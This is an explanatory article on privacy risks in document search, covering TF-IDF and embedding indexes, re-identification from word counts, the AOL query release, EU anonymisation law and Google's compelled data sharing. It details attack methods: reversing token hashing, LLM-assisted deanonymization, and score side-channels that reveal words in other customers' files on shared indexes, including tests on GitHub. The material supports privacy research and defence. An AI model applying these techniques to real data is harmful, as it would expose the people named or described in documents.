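# Privacy risks of bag-of-words and embedding models in document search

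## How search systems store documents, and what an attacker may see

A search engine converts documents in advance into a form that a computer can compare with a query in a fraction of a second. The two most common forms are bag-of-words representations and embeddings. A bag-of-words representation records which words a document contains and how often, but not their order. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, produces to represent the meaning of a text. Hospitals, law firms, employers and email providers all run search over documents full of personal details. Someone who never opens a document may still learn about the people in it from its word counts, its embedding, or the search service's answers.

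The task in all these cases is ad-hoc search: answering a fresh query by ranking the documents of an existing collection. Suppose a hospital keeps a searchable collection of 100,000 clinical notes without patients' names, and note number 48,213 reads as follows (the note, the village and all the figures about the collection are invented):

> The patient, a beekeeper from Ostley, came in with chest pain. The pain began after a bee sting. The patient takes lithium for bipolar disorder.

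### Word counts and the inverted index

As a bag of words, the note is a list of 20 different words with their counts: "the" three times, "patient", "a" and "pain" twice, and the other sixteen once each. The list doesn't keep the order of the words, so nobody can tell from the counts alone whether the pain came before or after the sting.

Raw counts rank documents badly, because "the" would matter more than "lithium". Search engines therefore give more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The standard weight, TF-IDF, multiplies a word's count in the document (its term frequency, tf) by its inverse document frequency. The latter is the logarithm of the number of documents in the collection, N, divided by the word's document frequency, df, which is the number of documents that contain it:

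weight = tf × log(N / df)

The second factor dates from 1972. Robertson, in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, reviews the attempts to justify it and finds good grounds for it in the probabilistic theory of retrieval. With logarithms to base 10, some of the note's words get these weights:

| Word | Count in the note | Notes that contain it | TF-IDF weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3 | 100,000 | 0 |
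| patient | 2 | 80,000 | 0.19 |
| pain | 2 | 20,000 | 1.40 |
| bipolar | 1 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| lithium | 1 | 500 | 2.30 |
| Ostley | 1 | 20 | 3.70 |
| beekeeper | 1 | 4 | 4.40 |

In the simplest scheme, a document's score for a query is the sum of its weights for the query's words. BM25, a widely used scoring formula, also sums weights but adjusts them in two ways. First, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. At common settings, in a note of average length, a second "pain" adds 37.5% as much as the first, and repetition can never raise the total above 2.2 times the weight of a single mention. Second, BM25 discounts long documents, which contain more of every word simply because they are long.

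The order of the table matters for privacy. Rare words are useful for finding both documents and people. "Beekeeper" is harmless by itself and "lithium" doesn't identify anyone, but a single record containing both can damage someone's privacy.

To answer queries quickly, the engine builds an inverted index, a table that lists, for each word, the documents containing it and usually how often it occurs in each. The entry for "beekeeper" might list notes 7,902, 31,440, 48,213 and 90,117, with one occurrence in each. For a two-word query, the engine finds the notes that are on both words' lists. Anyone who holds the index can do the same with "beekeeper" and "Ostley", and if only one note is on both lists, they have singled out one patient among 100,000 notes without reading any. They can also collect every word whose list includes note 48,213, which recovers that note's whole bag of words. Many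 indexes also record the position of each word, so that users can search for phrases such as "chest pain", and anyone who holds such an index can use the positions to put the words back in order.

### Embeddings and dense retrieval

A keyword search for "insect allergy" will not find the note, because the note contains neither word. Dense retrieval, which ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding, can find it.

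The encoder is usually a relative of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, set out how such a network gets from a sentence to a single vector. A lookup table first replaces each word with a list of numbers. The network then adjusts each list in the light of the surrounding words, so that the numbers for "pain" come to depend on "chest" and "sting". Finally it reduces the adjusted lists h₁ to hₙ to one, often by averaging them:

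embedding = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

An encoder of BERT's basic size turns a text into an embedding of 768 numbers, whether the text has five words or three hundred. In one common design, engineers train the encoder on pairs of related texts, such as a sentence and the one after it, along with unrelated sentences. They adjust it until the embeddings of paired texts point in similar directions and those of unrelated texts do not. At search time, the system encodes the query and compares the result with every stored embedding, typically by the cosine of the angle between the two.

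A person can't read a diagnosis by looking at an embedding's 768 numbers, but Song and Raghunathan warn against assuming that an embedding is safe to share because it is "simply a vector of real numbers". At four bytes per number, the embedding takes up 3,072 bytes, which is more than enough space for all 144 characters of the note. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can recover the text.

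Many dense systems now supply passages to chatbots, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual sequence in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Software cuts the documents into chunks, and an encoder turns each chunk into an embedding. When a user asks a question, the system finds the nearest chunks, reorders them and fetches their original text for the language model. The readable text must therefore still be stored somewhere, either beside the embeddings or in a separate place they point to. Mu and colleagues also report that the mainstream approach now combines dense embeddings, weighted words and full-text search. One system may therefore hold the beekeeper's note in three forms, and a defence that covers only the embeddings leaves the other two unprotected.

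### Forms in between

Some systems use a neural network to prepare documents but store something close to a bag of words. A later survey mistook the best-known early example for an embedding system, which matters for the privacy argument.

*Context-Aware Document Term Weighting for Ad-Hoc Search* (Dai and Callan, 2020) replaces word counts with learned weights, because a word may be frequent in a text without being what the text is about. The method splits a document into passages of about 300 words and runs each through BERT, which produces one vector per word. A single trained layer turns each vector into a number y, mostly between 0 and 1, for how much the word matters in that passage. The method then takes the square root of y, multiplies it by 10 or 100, and rounds to a whole number. It adds up each word's results over the passages, in some versions giving later passages less weight,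 and stores the totals in a standard inverted index in place of the word counts. BM25 runs on this index unchanged.

The index stores weighted words, not vectors. BERT's vectors exist only while the index is being built, so no embedding of the document remains afterwards for anyone to steal. The method adds no new words to a document, but it drops words whose weight rounds to zero. If the layer gave "lithium" 0.49, "beekeeper" 0.04 and "came" 0.001, then with a multiplier of 10 the index would hold "lithium" with weight 7 and "beekeeper" with weight 2, and would omit "came". This pruning gives little protection, because a word is dropped only if it scores below 0.0025, and even a low weight shows that the word is in the document.

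Dai and Callan's earlier method, DeepCT, also produces whole-number weights for an ordinary inverted index, according to *Context-Aware Sentence/Passage Term Importance Estimation For First Stage Retrieval* (2019). *Latent Terms* (2026) classes DeepCT as learned sparse retrieval, a family of methods that keep one slot per vocabulary word and use a model to set the weights.

SPLADE, a better-known member of that family, can also give weight to words that the text does not contain. The stored form of the note might therefore include "allergy" or "psychiatric", a guess about the patient stored as a readable word. A typical SPLADE vector has 20 to 200 non-zero weights in a vocabulary of about 30,000, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). ColBERT is closer to an embedding model, but it keeps a separate vector for each word of the document and compares these with the query's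 word vectors at search time, so the note would take up about 25 vectors instead of one.

Dai and Callan preferred words to embeddings for accuracy, arguing that a single embedding discards the original words and so loses exact matches. Their argument concerns how well a system can match a query, so it is not evidence that embeddings hide those words from an attacker. In the same year, Song and Raghunathan found that sentence embeddings do encode information about the exact words of the input as well as its general sense.

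### What the 2021 survey claimed

In *Privacy in Open Search*, Sousa, Kern and Guetl (2021) reviewed the privacy threats in ten retrieval tasks, covering ad-hoc search in one paragraph. They argue that a bag-of-words vocabulary may include words that refer to identities or to private attributes such as age, gender and location, which allows someone to re-identify a document even after its owner has removed the names. Their example for embeddings is Dai and Callan's weighting method, and they add that BERT embeddings can encode private information and be vulnerable to model inversion, reverse engineering and membership inference.

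An index of Dai and Callan's kind stores words, not embeddings, so someone who stole it could read the words directly without inverting anything. The survey's warning about embeddings may well be right, but this index is an example of the first of its two warnings, about re-identification.

For ad-hoc search, Sousa and colleagues recommend searchable encryption, which lets a server search documents it cannot decrypt, and multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. They suggest differential privacy, which provably limits how much one input can change the probability of any output, for several other tasks but not for this one. They ran no experiments, so they tested neither the attacks they name nor the two defences. Both defences protect against an untrusted server or partner. Neither helps a patient whose word counts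 the hospital has already published, and neither by itself limits what an authorised user can learn by asking questions.

### The attacks, applied to the note

The survey names its attacks without defining them for search, and researchers use some of the names for more than one thing.

Re-identification means linking data stripped of names back to the person it concerns. A neighbour who knows that Ostley has only one beekeeper, and who sees the note's word list, learns that the beekeeper takes lithium. The attack requires no machine learning. The taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides privacy attacks into data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference and model extraction, with no separate category for re-identification.

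Embedding inversion, the form that model inversion takes in search, means recovering all or part of a text from its embedding. An attacker who recovers only the words "beekeeper", "lithium" and "bipolar" from the note's 768 numbers has already done most of the harm.

In attribute inference, the attacker predicts a personal trait from the representation without recovering any of the text, for instance that the note's embedding belongs to someone with a psychiatric illness. To do so, they train a classifier on embeddings of texts whose trait they already know. Song and Raghunathan limit the attacker to about 10 to 50 labelled examples per class. They argue that with plenty of labels the task becomes ordinary supervised learning, and that the interesting case is an embedding from which the trait can be predicted after training on only a handful.

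Reverse engineering means using a search system's answers to work out a hidden part of it, such as its scoring formula or its encoder. Suppose the hospital's search page displays scores. A user who guesses that the formula is TF-IDF searches for "beekeeper" and sees the note score 4.40. Since 10 to the power 4.4 is about 25,000, and the collection has 100,000 notes, four notes must contain the word, including any the user isn't allowed to open. Reverse engineering usually reveals information about the system rather than a person, but a copied encoder or a known formula makes the other attacks easier.

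Membership inference covers two questions. The first, training-set membership, is whether the encoder's makers trained it on a given text. If the hospital trained an encoder on its own notes, an attacker who already has a copy of the beekeeper's note might test whether that note was used. Song and Raghunathan point out that this question can be trivial for single words, because when an embedding model is a table of words, every word in the table came from the training text. They therefore ask about words or sentences together with their context. The second question, collection membership, is whether a given text or word is in the documents that people are searching. An attacker might want to know whether the hospital holds any note about a beekeeper from Ostley, which would mean that the beekeeper had been a patient there.

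The document collection and the encoder's training set can have no documents in common. For example, if a hospital installs a ready-made encoder that was trained years earlier on public text, its notes are in the collection but not in the training set. Sousa and colleagues write mainly about attacks that recover training samples, but for the people in this hospital's notes, the collection is the greater worry.

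### Five attackers

What an attacker can do depends on what they hold.

An attacker with a released dataset has the most time to work. The hospital might publish its notes for research as word counts or embeddings, with the names removed. Anyone who downloads the file can study it unobserved for years and compare it with newspapers, business registers and other sources that appear later. If somebody invents a better attack, the hospital cannot recall or fix the copies already downloaded.

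Someone with access only to the search box can type queries and read the results, which may include extracts, hit counts or scores. This is enough to test whether a document is in the collection, and many queries may be enough for reverse engineering. The operator has some control, since it can log the queries, limit their number and hide the scores.

An attacker with an account on a shared service can also add documents. Suppose a company hosts search for two clinics in one index. It shows each clinic only its own notes but computes document frequencies over both clinics' notes. Four notes in the index contain "beekeeper". When the second clinic files a fifth, the word becomes slightly less rare, and its weight in the first clinic's notes falls from 4.40 to 4.30. The first clinic can therefore learn something about the second clinic's note from a change in its own scores, without opening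 the note.

A thief who steals an index has the stored representations, but not necessarily the documents. If the index holds words, the thief can read them. If it holds embeddings, what the thief can learn depends largely on access to the encoder. Song and Raghunathan consider black-box access, where the thief can submit any text and get its embedding back, and white-box access, where the thief also has the network's design and all its parameters. In both cases, Song and Raghunathan assume the thief has some text of their own to practise on, which is easy to gather from the internet. These assumptions are reasonable when the system uses a public encoder, but less realistic when the encoder is private and the thief took only the vectors.

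Whoever controls the server can normally read everything, including the original text, without an attack. When the owner encrypts the documents or disguises the queries, researchers usually assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which returns correct results but records everything that passes through it. *Privacy Preserving Information Retrieval* (De Faveri, Faggioli and colleagues, 2026) uses this model for people who disguise their queries. It also describes a more ordinary danger, an employee who reads the query logs and blackmails the person who made the queries. It notes that a search system that does not cooperate must be able to read a query to judge which documents fit it. Searching encrypted documents therefore requires a server that agrees to run a special protocol.

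### What each kind of evidence can show

A real disclosure proves that the harm can happen outside a laboratory, but it doesn't show how often, because nobody counts the releases that caused no harm. An experiment on a running service shows that the service leaked that day, but its operator may since have changed it. A laboratory attack gives a lower bound on the leak for one encoder and one kind of text, and if it fails, a better attack may still succeed. Only a proof gives an upper bound that holds against attacks not yet invented, and only for the quantity it bounds and under its assumptions. Tests of a defence have the same weakness as laboratory attacks, since they cover only the attacks the testers thought of. De Faveri and colleagues find that research on measuring privacy in search is limited and often relies on a defence's formal settings, such as the length of an encryption key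 or the epsilon of differential privacy. A privacy researcher they interviewed said that epsilon varies widely between mechanisms, and that changing it does not reliably change how much privacy a text actually gets.

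## Cases in which people were identified from their words

### The AOL release

The best-known disclosure of this kind involved search queries, not stored documents. On 4 August 2006, the research arm of AOL, an American internet company, publicly posted a file of about 20 million web searches that more than 650,000 people had made over three months. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but anyone who downloaded the file could still use that number to gather all of one person's searches. AOL's first chief privacy officer recalls in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, that academic researchers had been asking for such data. AOL deleted the file by 7 August, but people had already copied it, and copies are still online.

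Within days, reporters at *The New York Times* had traced user 4417749, who had made hundreds of searches. Many gave no clue to the user's identity, such as "numb fingers", "60 single men" and "dog that urinates on everything" (quoted from the newspaper by privacylawyer.ca, 2006). The reporters learned much more from searches for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", several people called Arnold, and homes sold in the Shadow Lake subdivision of Gwinnett County, Georgia. With the help of phonebook listings, they identified the user as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. When a reporter read some of the searches to her, Arnold replied, "Those are my searches", according to the extract in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (2006).

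Searches that mentioned a town, a housing development and a surname were enough to identify Arnold, and the numeric label linked all of Arnold's other searches to them. Arnold often looked up friends' illnesses, so even a stranger who correctly identified Arnold could have drawn the wrong conclusions about Arnold's health. *The NY Times puts a face on one of AOL's victims* (2006) also quotes sensitive searches by other users, such as "depression and medical leave" and "fear that spouse contemplating cheating".

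The risk to document search can only be inferred from the AOL case, because the data differ. AOL's file grouped many short texts by author over three months, and people often search for their own town and relatives, whereas a single stored document may mention a person only once. But a hospital that files notes under a patient number, or a company that indexes each employee's email, creates the same kind of grouping. Even one long document also keeps more words together than any single query does.

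### Quasi-identifiers and k-anonymity

Removing names deals with direct identifiers but leaves quasi-identifiers, pieces of information that can identify someone only when combined with each other or with outside knowledge. FPF's examples for search queries include locations, niche hobbies and medical conditions. In the invented hospital note, "beekeeper" and "Ostley" are quasi-identifiers.

The classic protection is k-anonymity, which requires every record in a dataset to match at least k − 1 others on all the quasi-identifiers. Publishers usually achieve this by deleting values or making them vaguer, for example by changing an age of 62 to "60 to 69". This can work tolerably well for a table with columns for age, sex and postcode.

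Word data is much harder to treat this way. Each word in the vocabulary is in effect a column, so there may be tens of thousands of columns, and each document has a zero in nearly all of them. The publisher can't tell in advance which words a neighbour or colleague might already know about. FPF points out that records in this kind of data are rarely very similar, so grouping them means deleting or generalizing so much that the data loses much of its value. For example, if the hospital changes "beekeeper" to "farm worker" and "Ostley" to the name of the county, more notes will look alike, but a doctor who searches for "beekeeper" will no longer find the right one.

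In Google's search logs, between 80% and 90% of queries entered worldwide over 13 months came from only one user each, according to the trade publication PPC Land's account of a 2026 European Commission decision. Queries are short, and longer documents should match one another even less often.

A dataset can also be k-anonymous and still reveal private information. If ten notes match on occupation and village, and all ten contain "lithium", a neighbour who knows that the beekeeper's note is among them learns that it mentions the drug, without working out which note it is. Combining two k-anonymous releases also does not guarantee a k-anonymous result.

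### How quickly a few words single out a document

Suppose the hospital's collection grows to a million notes and the words keep their earlier shares. "Bipolar" is then in 1% of notes, "lithium" in 0.5% and "Ostley" in 0.02%, or 10,000, 5,000 and 200 notes. If the words occurred independently of one another, the expected number of notes containing all three would be:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 × 0.0002 = 0.01

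If someone finds one such note, the chance that another exists is therefore only about 1%. Together, the three words probably identify a single document among a million, even though none of them is especially rare.

But words do not occur independently. Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for bipolar disorder, so suppose that 80% of the notes with "lithium" also contain "bipolar". Then 4,000 notes contain both words, rather than the 50 expected if the words were independent. If 0.02% of those 4,000 mention Ostley, the expected number of further matches is 0.8, and the chance of at least one rises to about 55%. If Ostley also has a psychiatric clinic, and notes mentioning the village are ten times as likely as others to contain both words, the expected number is 8. That is 800 times the figure from simple multiplication, so the document is probably not unique.

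The note is still not safe after this correction, because an attacker can try other words or more of them. Its 20 different words form 1,140 possible sets of three, and adding "beekeeper" to a set would usually leave far fewer matching notes. Several matching notes may also concern the same patient, so the words can identify a person even when they match more than one note. Counting matches in the actual collection, which is easy with an inverted index, is more reliable than multiplying percentages.

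A unique record identifies a person only once somebody connects the two, which is the distinction behind the title of Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*. The reporters made that connection with a phonebook, and the neighbour in Ostley can do it from memory.

### Removing names and hashing words

In the year after the AOL release, two overlapping groups of researchers tested obvious ways to anonymize search logs. Jones, Kumar, Pang and colleagues (2007), in *"I Know What You Did Last Summer"*, trained simple classifiers to infer a user's gender, age and location from a sequence of queries. Combining the three guesses narrowed the candidates to a group 300 to 600 times smaller than chance would allow, which would be roughly 1,100 to 2,200 people in a population the size of AOL's. The method remained accurate after they removed names and numbers from the queries, because many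 of the remaining ordinary words still depended on the user.

They also tested an attack in which an acquaintance tries to find someone in a large log by guessing what that person would have searched for. Combinations of small facts worked well. This attacker is more like the neighbour in Ostley than an anonymous downloader is, and doesn't need to infer the target's age or gender because they already know both.

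A second fix is to hash the words. A hash function turns each word into a random-looking string of characters, and always gives the same string for the same word. "Beekeeper" might become "7c1e" throughout the collection. A search engine can still match hashed queries with hashed documents, so the hospital could seemingly publish its index without publishing any words.

If the hash function is public, an attacker can hash every word in a dictionary and match the results to the codes. Adding a secret key prevents that, but every occurrence of a word still gets the same code, so the attacker can still count them. The code found in all 100,000 notes of the original collection is probably "the". Frequency alone won't identify a word found in only four notes, because many words are equally rare, but nearby words may reveal it. A code that often appears near the codes for "bee" and "sting" has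 few plausible meanings. Each word the attacker identifies makes the next one easier to identify.

Kumar, Novak, Pang and colleagues (2007), in *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-Based Hashing*, showed that statistical techniques of this kind could partly undo the hashing of a query log. They examined the consequences for names, addresses and sensitive facts, and concluded that hashing each word is unsuitable for anonymisation. The attack does not recover every word, but partial recovery can be enough to expose private information. Using a different random value in each document, as FPF recommends for hashed identifiers, would hide the repetition, but ordinary matching would fail because the same word would have a different code in every document.

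### Finding the author

A document collection can put its writers at risk, as well as the people they write about. An attacker with signed texts by many people can compare their writing habits with those in an anonymous text, even if that text mentions nothing personal.

Narayanan, Paskov, Gong and colleagues (2012), in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*, trained classifiers on blog posts by 100,000 authors, then used them to guess who had written other posts from the same blogs. The first guess was right in over 20% of cases, compared with 0.001% for a random guess, and the right author was among the top 20 guesses in about 35%. When the classifier could decline to answer, more than 80% of its answers were right, but it correctly identified only about half as many authors.

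Their classifiers relied on style, including common function words, punctuation and grammatical patterns. A bag of words keeps the counts of function words, unless the engine discards words such as "the" to save space, but it loses punctuation and grammar. It also keeps words about the author's interests, which researchers try to exclude when they study style alone. The 20% figure is therefore evidence that writing can identify its author at scale, but it doesn't estimate how well word counts would do so.

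Language models have since made it much easier to identify people from the facts in a text as well as its style. Lermen, Paleka, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that extracts identifying clues from a person's posts, uses embeddings to find similar profiles elsewhere, and then has a language model check the best candidates. They tested it on pairs of profiles they knew belonged to the same person, such as accounts on the forum Hacker News and the professional network LinkedIn. At its best, the system found 68% of the true matches while 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of accuracy.

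The Hacker News test used people who had linked to their other profile themselves, so that the correct matches were known. The 68% figure may be too high for people who want to stay hidden, since they may be more careful about personal details.

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested whether people could be identified from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had made public. The dataset contained 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Using widely available language models that could search the web, Li linked 6 of 24 scientists' interviews to particular scientific works, and in some cases to a single interviewee. A description of a research project served as the quasi-identifier, much as the housing development had for Arnold. The main change since 2006 is that identifying someone takes less effort, because software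 can now do the searching that once took a reporter.

Both 2026 attacks started from readable text. A bag of words alone would give an attacker the project's technical terms but not the sentences explaining how they relate, and neither experiment measured how much losing those sentences would affect the results.

### The legal test in the European Union

European data protection law applies to information that relates to an "identified or identifiable" person, but not to anonymous information. The law therefore covers a hospital's index if someone is reasonably likely to identify a patient from it, even if the hospital has removed the names.

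The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explains the current test for whether a person is identifiable. A person is identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others, by means reasonably likely to be used, in a way that allows them to be treated differently, even without learning their name. Under the draft's three technical criteria, data counts as anonymous if nobody can isolate a record, link it to other data, or infer information about an individual from it. Data that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but it needs further analysis. The board warns that identification is generally more likely to succeed against detailed records with many attributes. A bag of words fits that description. The board took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to SKW Schwarz's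 *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026).

Whether coded data counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this in *EDPS v SRB* (case C-413/23 P) on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank to comment. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, and kept the key. The Court held that comments expressing personal opinions relate to the people who wrote them. It also held that coded data is not automatically personal data for every recipient, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people the codes stand for.

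The agency still lost on an important point. When it collected the comments, it had a duty to tell the commenters who would receive them. The Court judged that duty from the agency's position at the time, and the agency could identify everybody. A sender still has obligations to the people who wrote the comments, even if the recipient can't identify them.

The board's draft applies this reasoning to a case close to the beekeeper's, in which a hospital sends extracts from patient records to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the institute holds personal data depends on its own ability to identify patients. A company that merely hosts the hospital's search index works on the hospital's behalf, so if the notes are personal data for the hospital, they are personal data for the company too. When a text is intended for journalists, identifiability is judged by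 what an investigative journalist with more than ordinary research skills could work out. By that standard, AOL's file would have had little chance of counting as anonymous.

Official statements about embeddings are less direct. Germany's federal and state data protection authorities discuss them in the DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance on chatbots that retrieve documents. It covers a system that stores the vectors with the passages, and such a system clearly holds personal data if the passages do. That doesn't settle whether a thief or a contractor who has only the vectors also holds personal data.

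An earlier paper by Hamburg's authority, HmbBfDI (2024), describes text inside a language model as surviving only in fragments of words, stored as numerical tokens and their embeddings. An English summary by the blog Adatvédelem mindenkinek (2024) adds that these differ from the identifiers in the Court's earlier cases, such as internet addresses. The argument does not apply as easily to a search index, where each embedding represents a whole passage, often about one patient. Under the board's draft, a link between data and a person also "need not be readily apparent and may require some processing to establish". If an attacker can realistically recover a note from the 768 numbers in its embedding, those numbers are hard to call anonymous, so whether they are legally anonymous depends partly on how well embedding inversion works.

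### Compulsory sharing of Google's search data

Twenty years after AOL published its users' search queries, the EU has ordered Google to share queries on a far larger scale, though only with rival search engines. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act covers data about queries, clicks and results, and requires Google to anonymise any personal data about the people who searched.

Google began offering a dataset in March 2024. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text within 13 months. PPC Land reports that Google's privacy thresholds removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries, and that only one company took a licence. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered a different method, which PPC Land describes in detail:

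1. Google removes account names, internet addresses and exact times, and breaks up each user's search history into separate queries. Up to three queries can stay together when a user was refining the same search.
2. It splits each query into names, addresses, phone numbers and single words, and drops the query unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each of these parts.
3. It drops queries longer than 95% of the unique queries in the same language.
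4. It makes locations vaguer until at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same location, language and type of device that day. If even a whole country has too few, it drops the query.

The second step removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries, because it counts the parts of a query rather than the whole query. In practice, 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, much larger than the minimum, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page.

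Google objected that common words can identify people in combination. This is a serious objection because, as the Ostley calculation shows, "bipolar", "lithium" and "Ostley" could each pass a 50-user threshold even if only one person had ever typed all three together. The Commission answered that the threshold works together with the other steps. This is a reasonable reply for queries, because they are short and the first step separates them from the rest of the user's history. A hospital could not use that step for its documents, because a search engine needs a record of which words belong to the same note, and the Commission's method removes that link.

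The order also protects only the person searching. If someone looks up a neighbour by name, Google must hide who searched but does not have to hide the neighbour's name. In a document collection, the people named in the documents are often the ones who most need protection.

Besides the technical steps, recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment, delete it after 13 months, make no attempt to identify anyone, and undergo regular independent audits. *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*, a post by Ted, a privacy consultant whom the Commission paid to help design the measures, acknowledges that the technical steps leave some risk. These steps are meant to prevent an attacker from reliably finding a chosen person's searches, reliably naming the author of a random search, or identifying large numbers of people by simple methods. A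 few identifiable records do not breach that standard. The approach would be much harder to defend for a public download like AOL's, because the people who download the data sign no contract.

Google told journalists that its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours. According to PPC Land, the Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers over at least two months, had ignored the contractual safeguards, and had chosen the worst cases. Even so, Ted reports that the designers of the proposed method excluded sponsored results, enlarged the geographic areas and raised the group threshold from 50 after experiments showed too much risk.

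The Commission's outside experts tried to reassemble separate queries into individual users' search histories. In one test, a language model proposed 30,000 possible groupings, and the experts examined the five most sensitive by hand. None of the correct ones directly identified anyone. In another test, the chance of correctly grouping queries on similar topics was as low as 10% in a pool of 1,000 queries, and for unrelated queries it was close to guessing. Very similar queries were easier to group. The experts first reported a 20% success rate for these in a pool of 5,000, but the correct figure was about 50%. Google criticised the tests for focusing on English and on queries from the same day. The tests are useful evidence about a particular kind of attack, but five groupings are too few to establish a low rate of identification.

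The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google challenged the order in court on 29 September and asked the court to suspend it. Under the Commission's timetable, the finished dataset was due by November 2026 and prices by January 2027, so rivals could receive data early in 2027 unless the court intervenes. The Commission can change the anonymisation rules if new tests show a problem.

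In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google on 2 September 2025 to share some search data with qualified competitors, as part of the government's monopoly case. The order provided for a technical committee to help settle the privacy safeguards, rather than setting out a detailed method like the Commission's. In July 2026, Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* described the American courts as still working on such remedies.

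### How often identification succeeds

The AOL case doesn't provide a success rate, because there is no public count of how many users the reporters tried and failed to find. They found several of more than 650,000 users, and had good reason to choose a user with hundreds of searches and a recognisable town. Dividing the number of people found by the number of users in the file would make the risk look tiny, while dividing it by the number of published stories would make identification look almost certain.

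Successful attempts may remain secret if the attacker is an employer, a former partner or a blackmailer. An attacker may also be wrong without knowing it. Arnold confirmed the reporters' guess, but most attackers can't ask the person. Experiments with known answers avoid some of these problems, although their rates apply to the people and texts the researchers selected. Li's 6 out of 24 is a quarter of the interviews examined, not of the 125 scientists or the 1,250 people in the release. To estimate the risk for its own index, a hospital would need to draw notes at random, give testers the knowledge a neighbour or colleague might have, and count both right and wrong identifications.

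## Experiments on running search services

A customer of a search service can sometimes use relevance scores to find out which words other customers' documents contain, even though the service never shows those documents. Researchers have demonstrated this on commercial services, using documents they planted themselves.

### How other people's files change a score

Companies that run search for many customers often put everyone's documents in one shared index because a separate index for each customer costs more. The search engine scores all the results using document frequencies from the whole index, and then a filter removes those the customer doesn't have permission to read.

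Büttcher and Clarke (2005), in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments*, were the first to describe this leak. A simple scoring formula is enough to show it. For a word that occurs once in a document, let

score = 1 + ln(N / (df + 1))

where N is the number of documents in the index and df is the number that contain the word. Suppose that N is 1,000 and that the attacker has a file containing the word. If nobody else has the word, df is 1 and the file scores 1 + ln(1,000/2) = 7.21. If one other document contains it, df is 2 and the score is 1 + ln(1,000/3) = 6.81. The attacker gets the same single result in both cases, but the score is about 0.4 lower in the second.

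The attacker doesn't need to know N. A long random string that nobody else would have typed has a df of 1, so its score serves as a baseline. Subtracting the word's score from the baseline gives ln((df + 1)/2), which doesn't depend on N.

The effect shrinks as a word becomes more common. A second outside document lowers the score to 6.52, but a 101st lowers it by only 0.01. The leak is therefore clearest for rare words, which are also the most useful for identifying people.

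In effect, this tests whether a collection contains a particular word. One clinic can put an unusual surname in one of its own notes and learn from the score whether the other clinic has a note with that name.

Büttcher and Clarke wrote about computers that several people share. Of the five desktop search tools they examined, only Apple's Spotlight filtered results from a single index that served every user. They suspected that Spotlight leaked in this way, but they didn't know its scoring formula and didn't attack it. They instead worked out the mathematics for BM25, whose scores also depend on the number of files and their average length. A user can calculate both from the scores of a few files of their own. Even a ranked list without scores lets a user closely estimate how many files contain a word. If the true number is 11,000, a user who can create 2,000 files can place it between 10,990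 and 11,111. Büttcher and Clarke suggested that an industrial spy could watch the counts for certain chemicals and learn which ones a company's secret process uses.

### Tests on GitHub and two other services

Several features of large services make such an attack harder. Outsiders usually don't know the scoring formula, and scores fluctuate as other customers add and delete files. The service also divides its index into partitions, called shards, each with its own document frequencies. An attacker can use a file to learn only about the shard that stores it, and the service doesn't tell customers which shard that is.

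Wang, Grubbs and colleagues (2017), in *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes*, overcame these obstacles on three services: GitHub, which hosts software code; Orchestrate.io, a database service; and Xen.do, which searched its customers' email and cloud files. They first tested their own installations of the search engine Elasticsearch and the database MySQL. In both, one user's score fell when another user added files containing the same word. In Elasticsearch, the score returned to its old value after the researchers deleted those files. They found the same leak in five hosted search services, two of them run by Amazon. Five other systems, including the database PostgreSQL, showed no leak, apparently because they kept customers' indexes separate.

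Wang and colleagues attacked only simulated victims on the running services. They controlled both the attacker's and the victim's accounts and generated random strings as the secrets. They also tested short random strings against other people's data to measure false alarms, but published only summary figures. The experiments show that the method works on a live service, but not how many real secrets it would have found.

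To map GitHub's partitions, the researchers created 1,026 code repositories and used changes in score to tell which ones shared a partition. After 104 hours they had found 191 partitions, and none of the last 100 repositories was in a new one. If there had been 200 partitions, the chance of finding no new ones with 100 repositories would have been only about 1%.

They then tested whether they could detect individual words. They planted 50 random strings in a victim's file and searched for these along with 50 strings they hadn't planted. In 50 repetitions, they identified every planted string and raised no false alarms. Finding the right partition took 19 minutes on average. A second file containing the same word lowered the score from 9.04 to 8.84, a change much larger than the ordinary fluctuation of less than 0.001 over a minute.

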